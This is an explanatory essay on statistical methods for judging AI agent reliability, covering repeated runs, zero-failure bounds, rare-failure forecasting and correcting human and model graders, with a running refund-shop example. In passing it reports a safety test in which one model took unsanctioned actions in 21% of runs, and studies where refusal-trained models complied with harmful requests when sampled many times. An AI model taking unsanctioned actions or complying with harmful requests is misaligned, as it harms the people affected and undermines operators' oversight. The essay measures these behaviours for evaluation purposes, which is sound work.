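Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated r for groups of similar problems on two benchmarks and got very different values. One benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, consists of school maths problems made from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. For problems from the same template, r was about 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 100 problems from only ten templates, this rose to 9.2 points. The usual 95% interval stayed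 about as wide as before, so it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, r was about 0.037 for tasks from the same repository. Yet 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random, because the effect of a small correlation grows with the size of the group. Qiu also found that the simple formula can be off by 13% to 35% when the tasks come from a small pool, so the figure of 36 runs above is a rough guide.

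Miller found the same problem in reading tests, where many questions concern one passage. On one such test, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. For repeated runs, Miller recommends averaging the results for each task and treating each task as one observation. Another option is to resample whole tasks instead of single runs, and Chandrahas's library can do this.

These corrections need a reasonable number of groups. With tasks from only two repositories, Qiu's resampled 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. Bowyer and colleagues also found that Miller's clustered standard errors were too small in small samples, and they got good results only from a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate. Qiu instead suggests taking r from earlier data. Using the results of ten earlier agents, Qiu could predict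 the typical uncertainty for the others to within 3% in most of the designs.

In a live deployment, the same request rarely comes up ten times, so records are more likely to cluster by customer, by product line, or by event, such as an afternoon when the payment system was down. The cars that Pan and colleagues studied illustrate the effect of clustering. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Its rate seemed to fall slightly over two years, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from no change.

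### Two agents that fail 10% of the time

Correlation between runs also matters to the people who use the agent. If agent A has a 10% chance of failing on any task, while agent B always fails on the same 10% of tasks and never on the others, a large enough log will show a 10% failure rate for both.

Agent B's failures are predictable, so its operator can avoid them by giving those tasks to staff. Retrying helps only agent A. A second attempt would reduce its failure rate to 1%, provided that something detects the first failure and that it did no damage. Retrying would not recover a refund paid to the wrong person, for example. If each agent has 20 jobs every night, A completes all of them on about 12% of nights. B never completes all 20, but its operator knows in advance which two it will miss.

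One way to tell the two apart is to measure the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, written pass^k. For a task with success probability p, this chance is pᵏ, and the agent's score is the average over tasks. For five runs, agent A scores 0.9⁵, or 59%, and agent B scores 90%.

The order of these steps matters. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports a programming agent that solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Raising 34.4% to the fifth power would suggest that the agent solves only 0.5% of tasks on all five of five attempts. The measured share was higher, at 15.5%, because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and hardly ever solves others.

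Raising an agent's observed success rate to the fifth power overestimates, on average, its chance of succeeding five times in a row. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs of a task, this method gives 0.8⁵, or 33%. An unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of five runs, out of the ten, that contain only successes, which is 56 of 252, or 22%. The bias is largest when there are few runs per task.

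Rabanser and colleagues use a different score, called outcome consistency. For each task they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and average the results over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. Agent B scores 1, and agent A scores 0.8², or 0.64. An agent that always fails would also score 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

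Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but this one is only partly independent. An agent with a 10% failure rate can't have a true score below 0.64, however erratic it is, and one with a 1% failure rate can't fall below 0.96. Some of the improvement in consistency from one model to another may therefore come from better accuracy. The score also depends on the number of runs, so scores from studies with different numbers of runs aren't directly comparable. With five runs per task, agent A would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, because small samples tend to underestimate how much an agent's results vary.

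Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, so the agent would have looked very steady to anyone who saw only that score. Sediqin and colleagues tested five agent configurations and found that 18% to 46% of tasks did not stay in the same band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs.

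Harder tasks seem to bring agents closer to A. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code three times on each of a set of planning and optimisation problems. Of the 32 easy tasks, the model solved 18 at least once and 7 all three times. Of the 34 hard tasks, it solved 11 at least once but only 1 all three times.

An agent's score can vary between runs of the same tasks even at temperature zero. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses between plausible next words, and setting it to zero should in theory make every run identical. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* repeated a 500-task benchmark ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature. Within each combination, including those at temperature zero, the best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic are enough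 to change a word, and the runs then diverge, often within the first few percent of their text.

A single pass through a benchmark therefore counts as only one run for measuring this kind of variation, even if it contains hundreds of tasks, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. Publishing only the best of several runs is more misleading still. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 and then 0.70. Either model could look better, depending on which run someone published.

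Two agents can also fail equally often and equally randomly but do very different amounts of harm. Rabanser and colleagues give each rule violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity. On this scale, one catastrophic deletion counts the same as four minor slips, which few operators would accept. Because averages hide rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a problem in itself. The refund shop can measure harm in money, since its ledger shows what each failure cost. Alongside the failure rate, it can report the money wrongly paid per 1,000 requests and the largest single loss.

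## What does a long run without failures show?

Suppose the refund shop checks its next 100 requests against the ledger and finds no failures. An agent that fails 1% of the time would have about a 37% chance of producing the same result. The clean record therefore sets an upper limit on the failure rate but can't show that the rate is zero. That limit depends on the number of runs.

### The rule of three

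If runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any failure rate above the 95% upper bound would produce a run of n tasks without failures less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small rates the bound is close to 3/n. Doctors know this rule of three from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it for samples of more than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), and ask surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

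| Clean runs | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

This bound is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval after 100 clean runs is higher, at 3.6%.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the shop needs 2,995 clean runs, which would take about 60 weeks at 50 requests a week. Even an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half of what the shop allows, has only a 22% chance of passing this test.

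One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate by more than half. The bound is then the rate at which there is a 5% chance of seeing at most one failure, which is 4.7% for 100 runs. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 runs if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail. An operator who plans 2,995 runs, and extends the test to 4,740 only if exactly one fails, gives the agent two chances to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

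It is easy to read too much into a few runs without failures. In the AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, while five other models took none in about nine runs each. With no such actions in nine runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on a model's true rate is 28%, so any one of those five models could be as prone to them as Mythos 5.

### Helwig's clean days

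Helwig reports that the hooks in his memory software ran without a failure for the final 20 days of his record, but he doesn't give the total number of runs. For ten of those days, 19 to 28 August, he reports 2,121 hook runs and no failures. From those runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.14%, or about one failure in 700 runs.

His full record, including the bad first weeks, has one failure in about 930 runs. At that rate, 2,121 runs would pass without a failure about 10% of the time, so the ten clean days can't rule out that the hooks were still failing that often.

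The full 20 days would give a tighter upper bound on the failure rate. If the hooks ran at their usual pace on the other ten days, about 1,300 times a day, the total would be around 15,000 runs and the bound about one failure in 5,000. But the 20 days start just after the last failure, and the formula assumes that nobody looked at the results before choosing where to start. The ten-day window fits this assumption better because it starts on the day Helwig installed a new measuring tool.

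The formula also holds only if the software stayed the same and the log recorded every failure. Helwig fixed several faults during the ten days. In one incident, the software took 8.1 seconds to work out reminders for a prompt, but the hook had a three-second limit, so the agent never saw them. The table for those days still lists no hook failures.

### How far testing can go

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone deployed an AI agent. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours between failures. On average, testing one copy would take more than a million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

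In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why critical aircraft systems face a similarly strict requirement. If such a system fails on average once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to check whether testers could save time by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. One program failed on 98% of inputs at the first stage recorded and on 0.08% after testers had removed six bugs. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

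Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Faults that often cause failures show up early, so the ones that remain take longer to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

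Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. If human drivers caused one death per 100 million miles, for example, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer.

Most agents face much easier requirements than an aircraft and receive far fewer inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years shrinks to 16 days for a system that receives one input a month. The refund shop could likewise replay thousands of requests in a simulation instead of waiting 60 weeks. But somebody has to check each answer, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years and found that cheap computing had made very long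 tests feasible. The main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test environment and the program that marks the answers. They also say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on the evidence its builders can collect, and that they had not set a fixed number, as was commonly believed.

### What prior knowledge can add

The shop may know more about its agent than the 100 clean runs show, and a Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge. The calculation starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the shop believes about the failure rate before seeing the results, and updates it with the results.

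The simplest prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean runs, it gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), as if the agent had completed one extra clean run. For 100 runs this is 2.9%, almost the same as the bound calculated without a prior. But if the prior was reasonable, the operator can now say that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 2.9%. Under the same prior, the chance that the next m runs are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so after 100 clean runs there is only about a 50% chance that the next 100 will all be clean.

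Statisticians also use the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. It gives a bound of 1.9% for the same 100 runs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can conflict in this way and recommends basing the prior on real knowledge instead.

Real prior knowledge can help a lot, but it's easy to see how much it contributes. Within a common family of priors, each prior counts as a certain number of clean runs. For 100 actual clean runs to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the prior must count as about 2,900 more. Nearly all of the evidence would then come from the prior, so a reader should ask what the operator based it on. Thousands of checked runs of a nearly identical agent would be a reasonable basis, but confidence in the vendor would not.

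Littlewood and Strigini's later article suggests another kind of prior, the probability that a system has no faults of a certain kind. This could suit a shop that passes every payment through a short piece of ordinary code, which rejects any refund larger than the original price. Suppose two operators each give this code a 50% chance of being flawless but disagree about how often flawed code would let through a wrong payment. If the first operator believes it would happen in one run out of ten, 100 clean runs should make that operator almost certain that the code is flawless. If the second believes it would happen in one run out of 1,000, the same 100 runs should raise that operator's estimate only from 50% to about 52%.

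*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also criticizes the rule of three because its upper bounds can mislead when people combine them. Suppose a refund takes ten steps and staff test each step 100 times without a failure. Combining ten separate bounds of 3% suggests that up to 26% of refunds could go wrong. But if the steps fail independently, the correct 95% bound for the whole refund is still about 3%, because ten steps that each failed 3% of the time would almost certainly have produced some failures in 1,000 tests. Comparing an upper bound with an observed rate can mislead too. A new prompt with no failures in 100 runs has an upper bound of 3%, but that doesn't make it worse than an old prompt with an observed failure rate of 1.5%.

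### What breaks the calculation for agents

**Runs of the same request tend to give the same result.** Suppose staff replay 20 old requests 15 times each and all 300 runs succeed. If the runs are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate for new requests is 1%. If a request always gives the same result, the 300 runs count as only 20 tests and the bound is 14%. The correct bound is somewhere between the two, but the shop can't estimate the correlation between repeated runs from its own record because every run succeeded. It has to use an estimate from other tests or use the 14% bound.

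Correlation also weakens the case for using a second agent as a checker. If each agent misses 1% of forbidden refunds and they err independently, only one in 10,000 gets past both. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often both fail. Butler and Finelli raise the same objection to aircraft software that relies on several separately written programs. They add that no feasible test could confirm that such programs fail independently at the rates that matter.

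**The tasks change.** Suppose the agent mishandles every refund to a gift card, and these refunds make up 1 in 1,000 requests. The shop then has a 67% chance of seeing no such refunds, and no failures, in 400 requests. Its upper bound of 0.75% on the failure rate is correct, since the true rate is 0.1%. If these refunds later reach 5% of requests, the failure rate rises to 5% without any change in the agent.

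**Some failures escape notice.** If staff catch only half of the wrong payments, 2,995 runs without a known failure show that the rate is below about 1 in 500, instead of 1 in 1,000. A clean ledger puts no bound on the rate of failures that leave no trace in it.

Pan and colleagues hold that evidence expires when the agent's model, tools or documents change, and that operators should retest whatever a change affects. This limits what a busy operator can show. If the shop edits its prompt once a month, each version handles about 217 requests, and a month without failures gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the failure rate. If results from earlier versions don't count, even ten years without failures would not lower the bound for the current version.

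Ignoring all runs from before a prompt edit is usually too strict, because most edits leave most of the agent's behaviour unchanged. The shop might count each earlier run as a quarter of a run. With 2,000 clean runs of the old prompt and 200 of the new one, it would have the equivalent of 700 clean runs and an upper bound of 0.43% on the failure rate. But the choice of a quarter is a judgement about how much the edit could have changed the agent's behaviour, and the shop can't work that out from the old runs.

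Repairs raise the same difficulty. After fixing the cause of a failure, an operator may want to remove that failure from the record and keep the successes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount. An operator who wants to be confident that the repaired system is at least as reliable as before must be confident that the repair added no new fault, and they see no way to establish this except by running the system for a long time. Agents that rewrite their own instructions or retrain themselves make such changes without an operator's edit. Pan and colleagues would treat each change that the agent keeps as a new version that has to qualify again.

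### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

A model's answers are partly random, so a request it handled well once may still go badly another time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each, but it complied at least once with 74% of the requests when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

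In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these hidden probabilities to predict failures in much larger samples. They estimate the probability that the model responds badly to each test request, then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

Suppose one request in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad response, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. These chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent shrank by a quarter when the number of requests grew tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst request in 10,000 will have a chance of about 10^(−2.25), or 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. Jones and colleagues fit such a curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect this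 shape.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

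Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. They note that this assumption can fail if attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it.

A forecast can also fail when the distribution is the same. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast based on 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of another 2,050 prompts.

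They trace such errors to the assumptions that the pattern in the highest scores continues beyond the test set and that the test set includes the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. If gift-card refunds are too rare to appear among the shop's test requests, the shop is extrapolating from ordinary refunds, and no curve fitted to those can show what happens with gift cards. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures follow the pattern. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A shop that rents its model from a vendor can rarely do that.

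Importance sampling instead makes the failures more common. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it complied with harmful requests more often, sampled its answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered model. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one customer's wording may not apply to the next customer's.

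The altered model must also fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model rarely produces some of the original's failures, the few that occur receive very large weights and make the estimate unstable. If none occur, the estimate is too low. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately provoking severe failures can itself be dangerous. This objection is stronger for an agent with access to a payment system than for a model that only writes text.

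The refund shop could try a version of the Jones method in a sandbox where no money moves. It would replay each of several hundred old requests 100 times, count the wrong payments for each, and extrapolate from the ten requests with the most. This would at least find requests that the agent handled correctly by luck. But these studies mostly examined single responses from a model, and the agent that Schwarzer and Niekum tested moved around a simple grid. How well such forecasts work for agents that take many steps with real tools is still unknown.

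### Why severity changes the answer

The rule of three counts a small wrong payment and a very large one equally. Suppose the refund agent overpays by £20 in 1% of requests, and in one request out of 10,000 it refunds a £50,000 wholesale order that it should have declined. The overpayments cost an average of 20p per request, and the wholesale refunds cost an average of £5. A run of 400 requests will almost certainly include an overpayment, but has a 96% chance of including no wholesale refund. It therefore provides little evidence about the type of failure that costs 25 times as much on average.

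An operator can therefore calculate the number of runs needed from the loss the business could bear. Suppose the shop accepts an average loss of 5p per request from wrong refunds, and the largest refund the agent can make is £5,000. If every failure could be that large, the failure rate would have to be below 1 in 100,000. Showing this would take about 300,000 requests without a failure, or 115 years at the shop's current volume.

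Pan and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's authority as if it were an untrusted service account. If the shop's payment software refuses any refund above £50 without a staff member's approval, the agent can fail as often as once in 1,000 requests without raising the average loss. The shop can demonstrate that failure rate with 2,995 clean runs. It can separately test the £50 limit, which is set in ordinary code that doesn't change when somebody edits the prompt.

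## Do the graders measure the same thing over time?

The calculations so far treat every recorded pass and failure as correct. But a new person or program grading the runs can change the recorded failure rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose a new employee takes over checking the shop's refunds and counts late ones as failures, which the previous employee didn't. The recorded failure rate goes up, and an operator who sees only the totals may start looking for a fault in the agent.

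### A stricter reviewer joins

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found this problem in a deployment at the recruitment firm micro1, which uses an AI agent called Zara to hold job interviews by video call. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 interview recordings in 14 batches, roughly two weeks apart. Their checklist covered nine areas, such as response delays, audio quality and the structure of the conversation. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into one index and expressed changes in that index in units of standard deviation, the typical spread of scores between interviews.

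Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each batch. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in a single batch. The raw averages improved by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but B was stricter, scoring 0.79 standard deviations below A on the same batches. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for this, the index rose by 0.10 a month and by 0.53 over the whole period.

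B's stricter scoring hid most of the agent's improvement. In the batch of 10 August, B scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43%. Because B's scores are 0.79 lower, this pulled the batch's average down by 0.34. Between 9 May, when A still worked alone, and 10 August, the adjusted index rose by 0.48, but the raw average rose by only 0.13.

A single index also hides changes in specific kinds of failure. While the index rose, the adjusted rate of critical failures, such as a dropped session, increased from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in May, then fell to 2.5% in August. Someone who cared mainly about critical failures would have concluded in May that the agent was getting worse.

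### Separating the reviewer from the agent

Zhang and Esposito's adjustment rests on a simple model:

score = agent's state + reviewer's severity + noise

The agent's state is the same for every recording in a batch, and each reviewer's severity is fixed. Noise covers everything particular to one interview. If reviewer A had scored every recording before 21 May and reviewer B every recording after it, a drop in scores could have come from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent, and nobody could have told which.

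Having reviewers score some of the same batches solves this. When A and B score the same batch, they are scoring the same agent, so the average gap between their scores measures the difference in their severity. A's severity stays the same from one batch to the next, so changes in A's scores measure changes in the agent. Two reviewers who never share a batch can still be compared through a third who overlaps with both.

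The adjustment works only if neither reviewer gets the harder interviews within a batch and each reviewer's strictness stays constant. Zhang and Esposito partly checked the second condition by computing the gap between A and B separately for each of the nine batches they shared. B was stricter in all nine, by 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations. The gap varied more than chance would explain but showed no trend, so the adjustment is accurate enough to measure a change over months but not the exact level of one batch. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.12 a month.

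Neither check would reveal whether both graders had become more lenient. The refund shop could test for this by mixing some of March's runs into August's batch without telling the graders which are old. Since the old runs haven't changed, higher marks than they got the first time would mean the graders have become more lenient.

A reviewer's severity also varies with what is being scored. B scored 1.40 standard deviations below A on response delays but only 0.13 below on conversation structure, yet flagged critical failures less often. The two mostly agreed about events, such as whether the video froze, and disagreed about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. This is a good reason for the shop to define a failure as something that can be checked against the payment ledger.

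A checklist can also miss what a reviewer notices. On a test version of Zara, one reviewer's average score for overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the checklist index barely changed.

### How long a reading stays useful

Even a perfectly graded evaluation describes the agent only as it was at the time. Zhang and Esposito estimated how quickly such a reading goes stale. In their model the agent's state moves by a random amount each week, so uncertainty about it grows after the last batch. If P is the variance of the estimate at that batch and q is the variance that each week adds, the variance after s weeks is P + qs. They ask when the corresponding standard deviation reaches D, the size of a change that the firm would care about:

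s = (D² − P)/q

They set D to 0.20, the largest change they saw around a software update. The weekly movement that micro1's change log didn't explain had a standard deviation of 0.086, so q is 0.086², or about 0.0074. Their forecasts imply that P was about 0.003. The result is (0.20² − 0.003)/0.0074, or about five weeks.

The horizon is very uncertain because it rests on only 14 batches. The weekly movement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.041 to 0.180, which gives a horizon of 21 weeks at the low end and one week at the high end. The horizon also depends heavily on D, the change that matters, because doubling D roughly quadruples the number of weeks.

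Most of the unexplained movement was a single jump in late May. When Zhang and Esposito allowed for a jump of any size at that point, their estimate of the remaining weekly movement fell to zero. The five-week figure spreads that one jump evenly over the whole period, so it doesn't mean that evaluations stop being valid after five weeks.

Operators who re-evaluate only after their own updates could still miss a jump like this one, since no update to the live agent was logged around the time it happened. Zhang and Esposito couldn't tell whether somebody had changed a setting outside the code repository, the vendor had altered the model without changing its name, or the mix of candidates had shifted.

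They also derive how often to evaluate. If a batch costs c, and each unit of variance costs the firm κ a week in bad decisions, the best interval is about √(2c/κq) weeks. They didn't know c or κ for micro1, so they don't recommend an interval. But because of the square root, a batch has to become four times cheaper before it makes sense to evaluate twice as often.

### Checking the scores against complaints

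Support tickets were a check that didn't depend on the reviewers. From May to September 2026, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. Zhang and Esposito compared the two because the same users file both through the same system, so a change in that system should affect both.

The number of interview tickets rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance, while technical tickets and the number of interviews grew faster. Interview tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month, although Zhang and Esposito had to estimate the number of interviews from job postings. Only some candidates who have a bad interview complain, and the sources of candidates changed over the summer. Any two series that both improve steadily will also agree, whatever the reason. The tickets therefore support the direction of the adjusted scores but provide little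 evidence about the size of the improvement.

No part of the deployment went without reviews, so Zhang and Esposito don't claim that the reviews made Zara better. They did look for signs that engineers were responding to the reviews. About 63% of code changes came within a week after the reviewers had signed off half of a batch, compared with 67% expected if the changes were randomly timed. The test could have missed an effect, since it detected the link only 37% of the time in a simulation where every code change did follow a review. To measure the reviews' effect, micro1 would have had to record which finding prompted each change and deliberately vary how much it evaluated.

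### Correcting an automated grader

Many operators use a language model to grade runs because it can check all of them cheaply. Zhang and Esposito point out that each new version of such a grader is in effect a new reviewer. An automated grader has two error rates that matter here. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good runs that it passes. The flagged rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

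flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 6% of the shop's runs. The estimated failure rate is 0.03/0.77, or 3.9%. In 1,000 runs there would be about 39 failures. The grader would catch 31 of them and also flag 29 good runs. Nearly half of its flags would be false alarms, even though it correctly passes 97% of good runs.

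If the vendor updates the grader and its specificity falls to 95%, the flagged rate rises from 6% to 7.9%, even though the agent still fails 3.9% of the time. If the shop keeps using the old specificity in the formula, its "corrected" failure rate rises from 3.9% to 6.4%, a larger false increase than the one in the flagged rate.

The shop has to estimate both error rates by having people check a sample of runs, including runs that the grader passed. That sample adds uncertainty of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. Write f for the flagged rate, r for the corrected rate, and s and c for sensitivity and specificity. With n runs graded automatically, and people checking m₁ failures and m₀ good runs, the variance is

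[f(1 − f)/n + r²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − r)²c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)²

Their recommended interval adds a small-sample adjustment. If the grader flags 120 of 2,000 runs, the results are:

| What the shop knows about the grader | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Both error rates exactly | 2.7% to 5.4% |
| Estimates from 50 failures and 200 good runs | 0% to 7.0% |
| Estimates from 50 failures and 1,000 good runs | 2.0% to 6.0% |

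Grading more runs automatically would hardly narrow the second interval, because most of its width comes from uncertainty about the specificity. When failures are rare, good runs vastly outnumber them, so a small error in the false-alarm rate matters more than a large error in the sensitivity.

If people have to check runs anyway, the shop could ignore the grader and count the failures in a random sample. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is more precise than this count, for the same number of human checks. By their condition, a grader that is right 95% of the time, on good and bad runs alike, helps only if the failure rate is above about 6%. At the shop's 1.5%, the grader would have to be right about 98.6% of the time. They also tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better, and none was accurate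 enough to improve on the human labels alone.

Prediction-powered inference uses the grader more cautiously. It starts with the failure rate that people found in a random sample, then adjusts it if the grader flagged runs in that sample more or less often than runs overall. Suppose staff find failures in 1.5% of the checked runs, and the grader flagged 5% of those runs but only 4% of all runs. The sample was probably slightly worse than average, so the method lowers the estimate by a fraction of the one-percentage-point gap. With a fraction of 0.3, the estimate becomes 1.2%. The method sets the fraction to minimise the estimate's variance, so a useless grader gets a fraction near zero and has little effect on the result.

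Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if failures are more or less common in the checked sample than in the other runs. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works in that case, but only if the grader's error rates stay the same.

A grader's error rates may change when the agent changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with one shared pair of error rates put Gemma 3 even further behind, by 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The grader was much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Prediction-powered inference with separate samples for each model got the direction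 right but put Gemma 3 about 15 points ahead. So when the shop changes its prompt or model, it should have people check runs of the new version before it trusts the corrected rate.

### Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect judge

An operator may only need to show that the failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that uses a small human-checked sample and a large sample graded by a language model. The test first converts the limit on the real failure rate into a limit on the share of runs flagged. With the shop's grader, an agent that fails 5% of the time would have 3% + 0.77 × 5%, or 6.85%, of its runs flagged.

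The test then lowers this limit to allow for chance in both the graded runs and the human-checked sample. With 2,000 graded runs, 50 checked failures and 200 checked good runs, the agent passes only if the grader flags fewer than 4.7% of its runs. To have an even chance of passing a test for "below 5%", an agent would need a true failure rate of about 2.2%. If the shop knew the grader's error rates exactly, the limit would be 5.9%. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from having to estimate those rates the "Oracle Gap".

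In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, Feng and colleagues' test kept the risk of approving a bad model at around the intended 5%. It did better than a test using the human labels alone, but only if the judge was good enough. Prediction-powered methods usually did better than both tests. Feng and colleagues prefer their test because it shows the operator how good the judge is.

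The paper describes the 5% guarantee as holding for finite samples, but its theorem allows the risk to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow. The paper also acknowledges that its bell-curve approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures. This matters for the refund shop because the paper's main illustration uses a limit of 25% rather than 5%.

### When the choice of judge is the main uncertainty

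Even two good judges may disagree. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much results depend on the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. When three language models graded 141 answers from a safety benchmark, differences related to the judge accounted for 73% of the variance in the overall score. Across the safety test and a test of political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included such differences, so the correct intervals would be roughly two to three times as wide as the usual ones.

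Collecting more data makes the problem worse. Messing drew samples of different sizes from Chatbot Arena and graded them with one judge and one set of instructions. With 100 comparisons, the usual 95% intervals contained the average result across all the judges and instructions about as often as they should. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because the larger sample narrowed the interval around one judge's result without bringing that result closer to the average. Using three judges and three sets of instructions on the safety test would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost.

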